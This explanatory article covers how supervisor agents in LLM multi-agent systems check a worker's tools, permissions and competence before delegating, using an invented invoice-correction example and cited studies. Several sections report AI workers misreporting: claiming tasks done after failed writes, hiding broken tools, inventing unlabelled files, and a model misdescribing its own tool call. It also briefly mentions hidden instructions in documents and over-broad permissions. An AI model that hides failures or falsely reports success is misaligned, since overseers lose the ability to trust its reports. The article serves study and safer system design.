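# Checking what a worker agent can do before delegating to it: capability lookup and confirmation in LLM agent systems

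## What a supervisor needs to know about a worker

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or look up a price by itself. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions outside the model that can, for example, search the web, query a database or edit a file. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

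One of those tools can itself be an agent. Microsoft's guide to this arrangement describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight to Paris and file the expense. That agent calls a travel agent with one instruction, to book the flight. The travel agent has its own tools for searching and booking, and it returns a line of text with a flight number and a price of $450. The first agent then calls another agent to file the expense. An agent that splits up a job this way is a supervisor, and the agents that receive the parts are workers. (Developers also call the supervisor an "orchestrator" or "main agent", and the worker a "subagent" or "executor".) OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a handoff, in which a specialist takes over the conversation. A supervisor remains responsible for the final answer, so a worker's mistake ends up in that answer unless the supervisor catches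 it.

Workers usually start with very little information. In Anthropic's developer kit for its Claude models, an ordinary subagent begins a fresh conversation with its own standing instructions. The supervisor passes it a single piece of text, which must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the worker needs. The exception is a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the supervisor's whole conversation. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which covers agents that write computer-checked proofs, describes the same isolation. The supervisor in that system can attach background notes, such as a memo from an earlier scouting worker, so that the next worker doesn't repeat the search.

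The supervisor gets just as little information back from the worker. Microsoft's outer agent receives only the final text, not the tool calls or retries behind it. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a worker could not open a World Bank page and did not report the failure, and the supervisor kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

A supervisor therefore picks a worker mostly by its description. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system for building personal assistants, describes this as an advantage of the design, because the supervisor needs to know only a worker's identity and the kinds of task it handles well. That is probably enough for many subtasks, but not when two workers have the same description and only one of them can do the job.

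### Tools, permissions and competence

In an invented example, a supervisor with three workers has to get 40 wrong invoice entries corrected in a company's database. Worker A can read the database but not write to it. Worker B can write to the invoice table but no other. Worker C is a small model with web search. "Handles invoice data" would fairly describe both A and B, but only B can change an entry.

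Workers A and B differ in permission, the authority to use a tool on a given resource. Worker A has a database tool and may well run on the best model of the three. It could find the 40 entries and work out what each should be, but its first attempt to save one would fail because it doesn't have permission to change them.

C fails for another reason, which is that no tool in its session can send a query to the database. Even with a stronger model and a database account with full write access, it could not correct anything. With its original small model and everything that B has, C could complete every write, but some of the new amounts would be wrong. The database would raise no error, because a wrong amount is still a valid number. In this case, C's competence is too low. A worker's competence is the probability that it completes a given subtask correctly when it has the right tools and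 permissions. Tools, permissions and competence together make up a worker's capability.

A worker's competence depends on the subtask, and it can fall quickly as the subtask grows. Suppose a worker corrects an invoice entry properly 98 times in 100. If its errors are independent, its chance of correcting a batch of 40 entries without a mistake is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A supervisor that knows this worker is "98% accurate on invoices" would still probably receive a batch with at least one mistake.

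Working software already keeps these parts separate, at least in its settings. In OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to workers in its Codex coding agent, a worker's file has separate fields for the model, the servers that supply extra tools, and the sandbox (the restricted environment that determines whether the worker may change files). One sample worker, which debugs web pages in a browser, has write access to the project but is instructed not to edit application code. If the model ignored that instruction, the sandbox setting would still allow the edit.

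Systems also differ in how a missing tool or permission shows up. When a Codex worker needs a new approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and the error goes back to the supervisor. In Anthropic's kit, a tool that the developer left out is absent from the worker's session, and the model continues without it, with no error or permission request. A supervisor that relies on error messages will therefore miss some gaps.

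Research systems categorize this information in slightly different ways. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes every agent by four items: instruction, context, tools and model. It classes the first two as working memory and the last two as capabilities. It has no separate item for permissions, so it could list identical tools and models for worker A and worker B even if their permissions differ.

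*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores permissions separately. In its test, a supervisor creates its own workers and chooses a model, a set of tools and a list of accessible files and folders for each one. The test then measures what share of the granted tool types each worker used and what share of the granted files it opened. Eleven of the twelve supervisor models scored between 67% and 80% on tools and between 37% and 49% on files; the twelfth did far worse on both. Part of the gap between tool and file scores may come from the counting, since access to one folder can bring in many files while tool types are few. Both scores also reflect only unused access; giving a worker too little would lead to failed tasks instead. Still, these models were clearly better at judging which tools a worker needed than which files.

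A supervisor also needs to know the worker's current state, which no description written in advance can cover. The worker may have used most of its budget, its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) may be nearly full, or the database may be down. Anthropic lets developers limit the number of turns a worker takes, and marks the output as partial when a worker stops at that limit. Codex gives each worker 1,800 seconds by default when it runs a batch job with one worker per spreadsheet row. If worker B runs out of turns after correcting 25 invoices, the other 15 are still wrong, even though its tools, permissions and competence have not changed.

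A worker's competence can change while its name stays the same. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code runs a worker on a different model if the organisation's list of permitted models excludes the one specified in the worker's file. In interactive sessions, it shows a warning when the main agent starts that worker directly.

### Giving a worker too much, or too little

A supervisor can err by giving a worker more than it can do, as when it sends the 40 corrections to A, or by withholding work the worker could have done. It makes the second mistake if it learns that A has no write access and rules A out entirely, because A could have found the wrong entries and drafted the right values for B to save. C could also have looked up a supplier's current address.

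Withholding work is harder to notice than assigning an impossible task. An impossible assignment leaves a failed write or a wrong invoice that somebody can eventually find, even if the worker reported success. When a supervisor withholds work, the job still gets done, but more slowly or by a more expensive model, and nothing in the record looks like an error. A developer who tunes a supervisor only against visible failures will therefore push it towards withholding.

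*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supervisor models delegate when they should. It marked 89 of its 166 workplace tasks as worth delegating in part and the other 77 as tasks the supervisor could do efficiently alone. Across eight models, the supervisor failed to delegate on 7.8% to 79.7% of the first group and delegated needlessly on 9.0% to 93.5% of the second. GPT-5.6-Sol almost always delegated and MiniMax-M3 hardly ever did, which put them at opposite ends of both ranges. This looks more like a fixed tendency in each model than a judgement about each task.

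They use "over-delegation" to mean handing out work that the supervisor had no need to hand out, regardless of whether the worker could do it. One of their comparisons bears on what a supervisor knows about its workers. With a few general-purpose workers available, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to delegate on 52.8% of the tasks that called for it. When the same model supervised specialised workers, such as a financial market analyst and an office report builder, that fell to 16.8%, but over-delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. More specific workers made the supervisor more likely to delegate, whether or not the task called for it.

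### The "Intelligent AI Delegation" framework

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind try to set out everything that a delegator, human or AI, should settle before and during an assignment. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles, boundaries and intent clear, and includes a way to establish trust between the parties. For example, a supervisor that sends B the 40 invoices also gives B authority to change the company's accounts, and somebody has to be accountable for the result.

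The framework has five requirements. "Dynamic assessment" requires the delegator to look beyond a worker's reputation and infer its current state: free computing resources, remaining budget, how full its context window is, its other work, and whether it has passed work on to others. "Adaptive execution" means changing workers mid-task when performance drops. "Structural transparency" means that records of the work should be good enough to attribute a failure and to tell incompetence from malice. "Scalable market coordination" means finding workers among large numbers of unfamiliar agents, which the paper proposes to do through markets where agents bid for tasks. "Systemic resilience" covers strict roles, limited permissions, and the danger of everyone depending on the same few models.

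The delegator would first split the job until each piece has an outcome that someone can check, a rule the paper calls "contract-first decomposition". It would then look for workers with the right skills and enough time at an acceptable price, and agree with them on how it will monitor progress. Permissions would cover only what the piece requires. A worker that delegates part of its piece could pass on only a subset of its own permissions. For the invoices, B might get write access to those 40 rows until the job is over, and return each correction with its supporting document.

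Trust, in this framework, is the delegator's degree of belief that a worker can carry out a task within the stated constraints and the unstated intent. The paper distinguishes trust from reputation, the public record of what a worker has done, which a worker can inflate by accepting only easy tasks. Trust is calibrated when it matches the worker's true capability. A delegator that trusts a worker too much assigns it impossible tasks, and one that trusts it too little withholds work. *Lost in Delegation* gives a small example of too little trust, in which a supervisor rejected a novel's publication date from a worker described to it as a specialist in factual questions, because it "remembered" a different year. Tomašev and colleagues add that a delegator must also judge its own abilities, since it always has the option of doing the task itself. They expect calibration to be difficult because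 current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

The paper proposes all of this without reporting an experiment, so it offers no evidence that a supervisor built this way would misassign fewer subtasks than one that reads a short description and guesses. Much of its machinery, including payments in escrow and cryptographic proofs of completed work, is also meant for agents with different owners. In the simpler, everyday case, one team configures both the supervisor and the workers. The paper mentions this case in passing, as delegation to a sub-agent "where capabilities are fully known". That description is reasonable for tools and permissions, which the supervisor's software can read from a settings file, but it greatly overstates what is known about competence, since a settings file doesn't record how often B gets an invoice right.

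### The authority gradient

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in capability, experience and authority that is large enough to obstruct communication. They trace the term to aviation and to a 1992 study of helicopter mishaps in the US Navy and Marine Corps. With such a gap, the senior person assumes knowledge that the junior one lacks and gives incomplete instructions, and the junior one notices problems but keeps quiet about them.

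The standard example is the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* recounts that the first officer doubted the plane had clearance, and that the flight engineer questioned it but then backed down. Airlines responded with training that made speaking up part of every crew member's job, and medicine later adopted the idea. Besides staying silent, people facing a steep authority gradient may adapt information to suit the recipient, as *Facilitators and barriers influencing patient safety in Swedish hospitals* notes. In a worker agent, this would look like an overly positive report.

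Applied to AI, the argument is that a capable supervisor may overestimate a weaker worker's abilities and send it a subtask that is too hard. The worker may then be reluctant to challenge or refuse the request, which the paper attributes to sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear) and a bias towards following instructions.

The first half of the argument applies easily to agents, since it requires only that the supervisor understand its worker poorly. The second half, that the worker will stay quiet about problems, is less certain to apply, because junior doctors stay quiet partly for fear of retribution and we need not assume that a worker model fears anything. Trainees are also more willing to raise some problems than others. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites a finding that 71% would raise a safety threat with a senior physician, but only 20% would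 raise unprofessional behaviour. If models vary as much between kinds of problem, a worker might readily report a missing tool but never mention that the task is beyond its ability.

Some of a worker's reluctance to ask questions may come from the tools it is given rather than from the model. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every subagent except a fork, even if the developer has listed it. A worker that becomes unsure at the twentieth invoice then has no direct way to ask the person who wanted the corrections.

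## What happens when a worker is given a task it cannot do

Suppose the supervisor reads that worker A "handles invoice data" and sends all 40 corrections to it. Worker A works out the right amounts, but its first attempt to save one fails because its account has read-only access.

Instead of stopping to report the error, A puts the 40 correct amounts in a spreadsheet and tells the supervisor, "I have corrected all 40 invoices." The supervisor sees this message but not the error, so it moves on. One worker adds up the quarter's invoices from the database, where the 40 amounts are still wrong. Another uses the spreadsheet to email suppliers their new balances. By the time a supplier notices that the figures don't match, the database error is several steps back in a log that nobody had reason to check.

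A worker's mistakes spread because other agents tend to accept what it sends them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory's shifts, and the shipping agent books a fleet of trucks, all before a manager notices.

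Giving a worker a task it cannot do is likely to lead to one of four outcomes, or a mixture of them. A's run above combined the last two.

| Outcome | What the supervisor receives | What A's log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A message that A cannot write to the invoice table | At most a failed write or two, then the message |
| Endless retries | Nothing, or a notice that A reached its limit | The same write request over and over, with the same error |
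| Quiet substitute | A plausible result from another source or in another form | A failed write, then calls to a different tool or file that the final message leaves out |
| False report of success | A statement that A corrected the entries | No successful write before the statement |

Checking for a successful write for every correction A claims is safer than only searching the log for errors, because a tool missing from A's session produces no error.

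Retries are easier to spot, but they can be expensive. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented failures in working systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. Instructions don't reliably prevent retries, so a limit enforced by software is a better safeguard. In the web searches that *Lost in Delegation* analyses, 9% of follow-up queries only reworded the previous one, such as "2025 real GDP growth Turkey" after "Turkey real GDP growth 2025". When the researchers told two models not to repeat themselves, the rate fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for one and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for the other.

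An open refusal is the best of the four outcomes, but it leaves the invoices uncorrected. Reid and colleagues point out that when one agent needs a tool another agent has, the task stalls unless at least one of them realises this.

### Agents that hide a missing tool

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured how often agents choose the last two outcomes. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool or file didn't work as the request assumed, and checked whether the final message disclosed the problem. (This differs from the false continue rate, which counts how often an agent goes ahead with an infeasible task, whatever it reports afterwards.)

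They call the behaviour "agentic upward deception" and define it by comparing two things: the agent's final report, R, and the full record of what it did, τ. A function Φ gives 1 if the task with goal g looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

which can only happen when the report scores 1 and the record scores 0. A's message about the invoices meets this definition. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, so it would also cover a model that had simply lost track of a failed step.

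The table gives the share of runs in which agents did not disclose the problem. The third row counts only runs in which the agent also used the wrong file.

| Problem | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is readable | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
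| The task requires a download, and there is no download tool | 72% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The document to download does not exist | about 60% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

The missing download tool is the closest match to a subtask given to a worker that can't do it. GPT-5 did not disclose the failed download in 72.5% of those runs, even though it disclosed the problem every time the document didn't exist. Disclosing one kind of obstacle is therefore weak evidence that a model will disclose another.

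Some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. They did this in 22% of the runs without a download tool and in about 45% of the runs where the document didn't exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it usually labelled them as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest. An unlabelled file is especially dangerous in a system with several workers, because the next worker to open it has no sign that it is fake.

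In many runs, the agent had clear evidence of the problem before it answered. One log contained the line "Dose found: None", and the agents that failed to find a dose for the drug Xarelto still gave a specific one. That makes ignorance of the problem an unlikely explanation, although it doesn't establish a motive.

These rates are probably out of date for the newest models, since all 11 models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Each single-model rate also rests on only about 40 tasks, and the judge, GPT-5, was one of the models tested. More recent evidence on this exact behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Rates still vary enough between models that a developer should test the particular model they plan to use.

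### Why a model might report work it hasn't done

One likely reason is how developers score agents. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. An agent that can't open a file scores 0 if it says so. If it guesses, with probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so it does better on average by guessing whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0. If the agent's probability of being right is p, guessing raises its expected score only when p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold rises to 90%. An overconfident agent would still guess too often because it would overestimate p.

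Many benchmarks have no such penalty, including two of the studies in this section. *Lost in Delegation* counts the share of correct answers, and MS-Eval counts the share of completed tasks. These scores are reasonable for comparing ways of organising agents, but they give a developer choosing a worker no reason to prefer a model that admits failure over one that makes something up. If training rewards work the same way, they will tend to favour the model that makes something up.

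Similarly, Guo and colleagues suggest that training favors answers that look helpful and complete over answers with verifiable support. They also point out that a tool error usually reaches the model as short text with no instruction about what to do next, so the model may treat it as a minor glitch. They didn't test either explanation directly, but they did test how the wording of a request affects three of the models.

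Some tasks required the agent to choose from several options or reply in a fixed format. Removing this requirement cut undisclosed failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A multiple-choice answer usually has no room for "I couldn't open the file". A supervisor creates the same problem when it tells A to "return only the corrected amounts".

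An explicit instruction not to guess and to report any problem also reduced the rates for the three models, from 64–83% to 25–50%. That is a good improvement for a sentence or two in the brief, but it still leaves too many hidden failures for a supervisor to rely on the worker's report.

A stronger model won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) finds that "tool hallucination", in which a model invents a tool or misuses an irrelevant one, gets worse as training improves the model's reasoning. If a developer gives A a better reasoning model but not write access, A might therefore produce a more convincing false report.

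### What goes wrong when the worker is capable

A delegated task can fail even if the worker has everything it needs. In *Lost in Delegation* (November 2026), by Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, the supervisor and worker were always the same model, and the worker had the search tools that a single agent would have had. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from the handover, not from a less competent worker.

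The researchers used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) and asked for the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' GDP growth rates and product launch years. Most requests covered several items that a supervisor could hand out one by one. Half of the conditions concerned facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data ends), and half concerned later facts.

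In the first set-up, a model answered without tools. In the second, a single agent searched the web itself. In the third, "forced delegation", a supervisor without web access had to send every item to a worker that could search. In the fourth, "optional delegation", the supervisor could also answer from memory.

For facts after the cutoff, average accuracy was 0.01 without tools, 0.75 for the single agent, 0.66 with forced delegation and 0.64 with optional delegation. For earlier facts, the single agent and forced delegation both scored 0.77, and optional delegation scored 0.74. Delegation therefore lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points when the supervisor's training data probably included something about the subject, and by about ten when it didn't.

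Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures fell from 0.89 alone to 0.35 with forced delegation, while Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions. The datasets for recent facts are also small, with only 12 to 30 requests each. A shortage of searches overall can't explain the losses, because the system with workers had the larger search limit. For n items, the single agent could run 2n searches, while the supervisor could call workers 2n times and each worker could search twice, for a total of 4n.

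One cause was that supervisors added wrong details to their requests. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of a song with the same title. The worker correctly answered 2015 for the song, but the user had asked about the novel. When GPT-5 delegated and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time for recent titles, compared with 76% to 93% for older books.

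A worker doesn't always recover from such a mistake, even when it finds the right information. GPT-5 described another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, as a film. The worker found evidence of the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the supervisor used that as its final answer.

Supervisors also missed failures on the worker's side. Websites often blocked the agents from opening pages. Single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent can see which page failed and try another, whereas a supervisor has only the worker's report. The comparison is not fully controlled, since the delegated runs were blocked more often and may have involved harder items.

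Telling workers to report pages they can't open had mixed results on the recent GDP questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 with optional delegation, still far below the 0.89 it achieved alone. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62 in the same two settings. This may be because a supervisor that is told about a blocked page still can't search for itself and can only send another worker to try.

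Supervisors sometimes treated correct answers as wrong, too. They openly challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, but they sent the same task out again after 6.4% of correct answers on older facts and 8.8% on recent ones. This repetition wastes calls more than it causes errors.

In the invoice example, sending the corrections to B instead of A would solve the permission problem but not these other problems. If the supervisor named the wrong supplier in its brief, B could save 40 wrong amounts without getting an error.

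### Workers with restricted tools

MS-Eval (Ding and colleagues, October 2026), which tests whether supervisors delegate when they should, is closer to the invoice example because its workers have different tools. In the version with specialised workers, four investigators and a planner can only read, and two workers can make changes. The supervisor's instructions describe the workers and tell it not to give writing tasks to the read-only ones. Of the 89 tasks that call for delegation, 44 need both an investigator and a worker that can make changes, so the supervisor has to separate the reading from the writing.

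The researchers scored the assignments against plans they had annotated in advance. They labelled each piece of work by its function, such as reading a course website or writing a spreadsheet, and counted how many of the pieces each supervisor handed out matched the plans. The best supervisor, GLM-5.3, handed out 56.9% of the planned pieces, and 46.4% of what it handed out matched the plans. GPT-5.6-Sol handed out 66.7% of the planned pieces, but only 29.6% of what it handed out matched.

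Those scores don't measure how often a supervisor gave a worker a task it couldn't do. A piece can also fail to match because the supervisor should have done it alone. This was probably common for GPT-5.6-Sol, given how much it over-delegated. Ding and colleagues list "capability mismatch" as a cause of failure, but they group it with other causes, such as wrong tool use, and give no separate rate.

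MS-Eval offers better evidence on what happens after a worker returns a bad result. It ran each of eight models on 166 tasks, once alone and once with workers available. In 124 of the 1,328 model-task pairs, the model succeeded alone but failed when it could delegate. MS-Eval attributes more than half of those failures to later steps using workers' failed or unchecked results. This explained 33 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 45 such failures and 14 of Claude Sonnet 5's 22.

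In one of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, a read-only data analyst took a few steps and returned a summary that left out important information. The workers that produced the spreadsheet, the notes and the email all relied on that summary. The model failed the task after 41 steps, although it had completed the same task alone in 21.

In another 130 pairs, the model failed alone but succeeded when workers were available, although in many of these it never used one. With workers available, Qwen3.8-Max completed 20 tasks it had failed alone and failed only three it had completed alone. In seven of the 20, the researchers credit workers that checked the results and fixed errors, so agents can keep bad results from spreading by checking for them.

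Good assignment alone may not be enough. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotated plans, its match with them rose to 92.5% on a measure that combines coverage and accuracy, but its success rate on the tasks it delegated was about the same as when it worked alone. The researchers designed the plans mainly to save time and keep the supervisor's context short, so this is not a clean test of whether better matching prevents failures.

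### How often capability is to blame

Researchers have tried to sort failures in multi-agent systems by cause, but their categories don't isolate capability mismatches very well. In an early and influential paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to study seven systems on more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. According to a summary in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, 42% of failures came from specification (how developers set up the task and roles), 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from poor verification. The later conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* expanded the collection to more than 1,600 annotated records.

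The failure with A would fit all three groups because the supervisor gave A the wrong role, A didn't pass on the error, and nobody checked the database. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets one failure have several labels for this reason. The percentages from Cemri and colleagues describe systems from early 2025, so they are mainly of historical interest.

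Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, do have a category for capability. Their annotators examined the messages between agents in 824 logs and sorted the errors into four types:

- Signal corruption (36.8%): an agent passes on a wrong intermediate result.
- Data gap (29.1%): a message leaves out a necessary detail, such as a unit or a condition.
- Referential drift (27.3%): agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing.
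- Capability gap (6.8%): an agent receives work outside its role, such as algebra for an agent set up to explain things.

The 6.8% figure probably underestimates how often workers receive tasks they can't do. An annotator who read only A's message, "I have corrected all 40 invoices", would see a false statement passed to the next agent and might well label it signal corruption rather than a capability gap. The examples of capability gaps also cover only skill, not missing tools or permissions. Still, data gaps and referential drift together make up 56% of the errors, so the brief is a good thing to check first when a delegation fails.

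### Finding the cause of a failed delegation

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, argues that diagnosis should identify the mechanism behind a failure as well as the agent or step responsible. A log is often not enough to identify the mechanism, and the worker's own explanation can be wrong. A developer describes one such case in a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*. GPT-5.5 had called a web crawler with a line of code in place of a web address. It then claimed that it had requested a different tool and that the developer's software had redirected the call.

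A more reliable method is to rerun the subtask, changing one thing at a time. For the invoices, the developer would copy the database and restore the copy to its original state before each run. They would judge success by the entries in the copy, because relying on A's reports would count false claims as successes.

The developer first repeats the original run without changes, because models can behave differently each time. If A succeeds in, say, eight of the next ten runs, the first failure was probably an ordinary mistake. If A fails every time, the developer gives the same model the same brief and changes only the tools and permissions, here by letting A write to the copy. If A then succeeds, the original problem was a capability mismatch.

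If A still fails, the developer restores the original permissions and improves the brief, for example by naming the table and listing the 40 invoice numbers. If A then succeeds, the brief was at fault. The developer should also run A with both changes, since it may have lacked write access and had the wrong table name. If A fails even then, its competence is the likely problem, and the developer can try a stronger model with the same tools and brief.

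The number of runs needed to diagnose a failure depends on the suspected cause. A missing permission produces the same error every time, so one or two runs with the permission added may be enough to confirm the cause. Judging competence takes more runs. If a worker fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a worker with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

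The developer also has to keep the definition of success fixed. A new brief might tell A to draft the amounts and leave the saving to B. That is a sensible way to correct the invoices, but it gives A a different subtask, so A's success wouldn't prove that the first brief was unclear. Similarly, a line telling A to report errors might turn its false claim into an honest refusal. The supervisor could then send the work to B, but A would still have failed because it had no permission to write.

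## Listing what a subtask needs and comparing it with the worker's tools and permissions

The corrections needed write access, which worker A's account lacked. Both facts were available before the run, so the supervisor could have found the mismatch then. To do so, it needs a written list of what the subtask requires and a way to compare that list with each worker's tools and permissions.

### Writing the requirement list

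A requirement list describes the subtask without mentioning any worker. For the invoices, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the 40 corrections |
|---|---|
| Tools | A database tool that can read and update entries |
| Data | The invoice table, and the suppliers' original bills, attached to the brief |
| Permitted side effects | New amounts in those 40 entries; no deletions and no emails to suppliers |
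| Input size | 40 entries and about 80 pages of bills |
| Output format | One line per invoice with the old amount, the new amount and the page of the bill, or the reason for leaving it uncorrected |
| Time and budget | 30 minutes and at most 150 tool calls |
| Check on the result | Code reads the 40 entries back from the database, and a person compares five of them with the bills |

Side effects are easy to leave out, because "correct these 40 invoices" sounds complete without them. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether a user's limits are preserved as agents delegate work, treats the goal and those limits separately. An agent later in the chain can receive the goal without learning what the user ruled out.

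The output format should let the worker report failures. Guo and colleagues found that agents hid more problems when they had to answer in a fixed format, so the list above includes a place to report any invoice the worker couldn't correct.

### Comparing the list with each worker

The first three rows of the list translate into pairs of a tool and an action, such as "database, update invoices". Let R be the pairs the subtask requires, T the pairs the worker's tools make possible, and P the pairs the worker has authority to use. The supervisor's software can usually read T from a settings file or a published profile, and P from the access rules of the database. The assignment passes only if

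R ⊆ T ∩ P,

which means that every required pair appears in both T and P. Here R contains two pairs, "read invoices" and "update invoices", both through the database tool.

| Worker | T | P | T ∩ P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | read, update | read | read | Fails: no permission to update |
| B | read, update | read, update | read, update | Passes |
| C | web search | web search | web search | Fails: no database tool and no database permissions |

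Giving C a database account with full write access would add "read" and "update" to P but not to T. The overlap would still contain only web search, so C would still fail.

Ordinary code can do all of this without a language model. In Python, it takes two subtractions:

```python
def missing(R, T, P):
    return {"tools": R - T, "permissions": R - P}
```

If both results are empty, the worker passes. For A, the first result is empty but the second contains "update invoices", so A fails, and that entry is what the supervisor needs to fix. The code returns the same result for the same inputs and takes very little compute.

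The comparison depends on consistent names. If the list has "update invoices" and the database rules have "write invoices", B fails even though both names mean the same thing. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, accepts this problem in exchange for predictability, and matches two permissions only if their names are identical byte for byte, with no wildcards. Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026) allows more structure. A permission can limit a tool's inputs to a list of values or a range of numbers, and code checks whether one list or range fits inside another. That suits limits such as "amounts up to $10,000", which would be impractical to write out as separate pairs.

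Input size, time and budget are numbers, so the code compares each with what the worker has left. A worker with 100 tool calls left does not meet a requirement of 150, even if it has the right permissions.

Producing R is the harder part. Jobs arrive in plain language, so a language model will often have to draft the list, and the code can't check whether the draft is right. *CAPMAS* (2026), which presents a system for passing privileges between agents, similarly notes that tokens that can only lose authority as agents pass them on prevent a worker from gaining privileges but don't determine which privileges a request needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt could make the list too broad. For recurring subtasks, a developer can avoid much of this problem by writing the list once and reusing it.

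### Choosing a repair when the check fails

When a worker fails, the supervisor can choose another worker, split the subtask, or arrange for the missing tool or permission.

If another worker passes the check, the simplest fix is to use that worker, because nobody's authority has to change. Here the supervisor would send the corrections to B, though B may be busy, more expensive or worse at working out the right amounts.

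Splitting makes sense when the worker that failed is good at part of the job. A could find the incorrect entries and draft the new amounts, which requires only "read invoices", and B could save them. This also keeps write access away from the worker that reads outside documents. If a supplier's bill contained hidden instructions to change other entries, A could not carry them out. However, B could still save a bad amount that A passed on. The split also adds a handover, a step where *Lost in Delegation* found that supervisors introduce mistakes. Passing the amounts as a table rather than in prose should reduce the risk of such mistakes.

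Granting the missing item is the obvious fix when no other worker can do the job and the gap is small. Worker A needs only a permission, while worker C also needs a tool. The supervisor can pass on only a permission it holds. Otherwise it has to ask someone who holds it, and Hassan requires any such widening of permissions to be a separate step that the person consenting can see.

An agent's permissions also tend to accumulate. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe a user who first gives an agent very few permissions and approves each request for more. The user soon clicks OK without thinking, then grants broad access to stop the interruptions. The researchers call this "authority creep".

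It is sensible to look for another worker first, then consider splitting the subtask, and grant new access only if neither works. Granting access comes last because a careless grant can remain in place for every later job, while a poor choice of worker or a clumsy split wastes only one run. If A gets write access, it should cover only the 40 entries and end when the job does.

### Why permissions need a separate check

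Permissions deserve their own check partly because A and B have the same tools, so a tool list can't tell them apart.

The other reason is that a worker can have too much authority, which the test R ⊆ T ∩ P does not detect. A developer could make every permission check pass by giving each worker the user's entire account. CAPMAS warns that one agent's hallucination could then affect every service the user can reach. *DelegateGuard* (2026) calls the underlying fault "delegation without attenuation" (narrowing), in which a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long.

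The excess permissions are P − R, the ones the worker has but the subtask doesn't require. If B can update all 12,000 entries in the invoice table and the subtask requires updating only 40, B has excess permission on the other 11,960. Ideally, P = R, so that the worker has only the permissions it needs.

Models that hand out permissions don't reach this ideal by default. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a supervisor to grant less. In one task, about a disputed land boundary, the untrained model gave an image analyst the whole folder of satellite imagery and three tools, for reading files, searching their contents and finding them by name. The trained model gave the analyst two images, one metadata file and only the reading tool. This is a single case, but it fits the low file scores in *ClawArena-Team*, where, under most supervisors, workers opened less than half of the files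 they were given.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places to apply the limit. For the invoices, they would be:

- which tools B can see at all
- whether the current step needs the tool B has selected
- which entries and amounts B puts in the request
- how much of each entry comes back to the model, with bank details removed, for example
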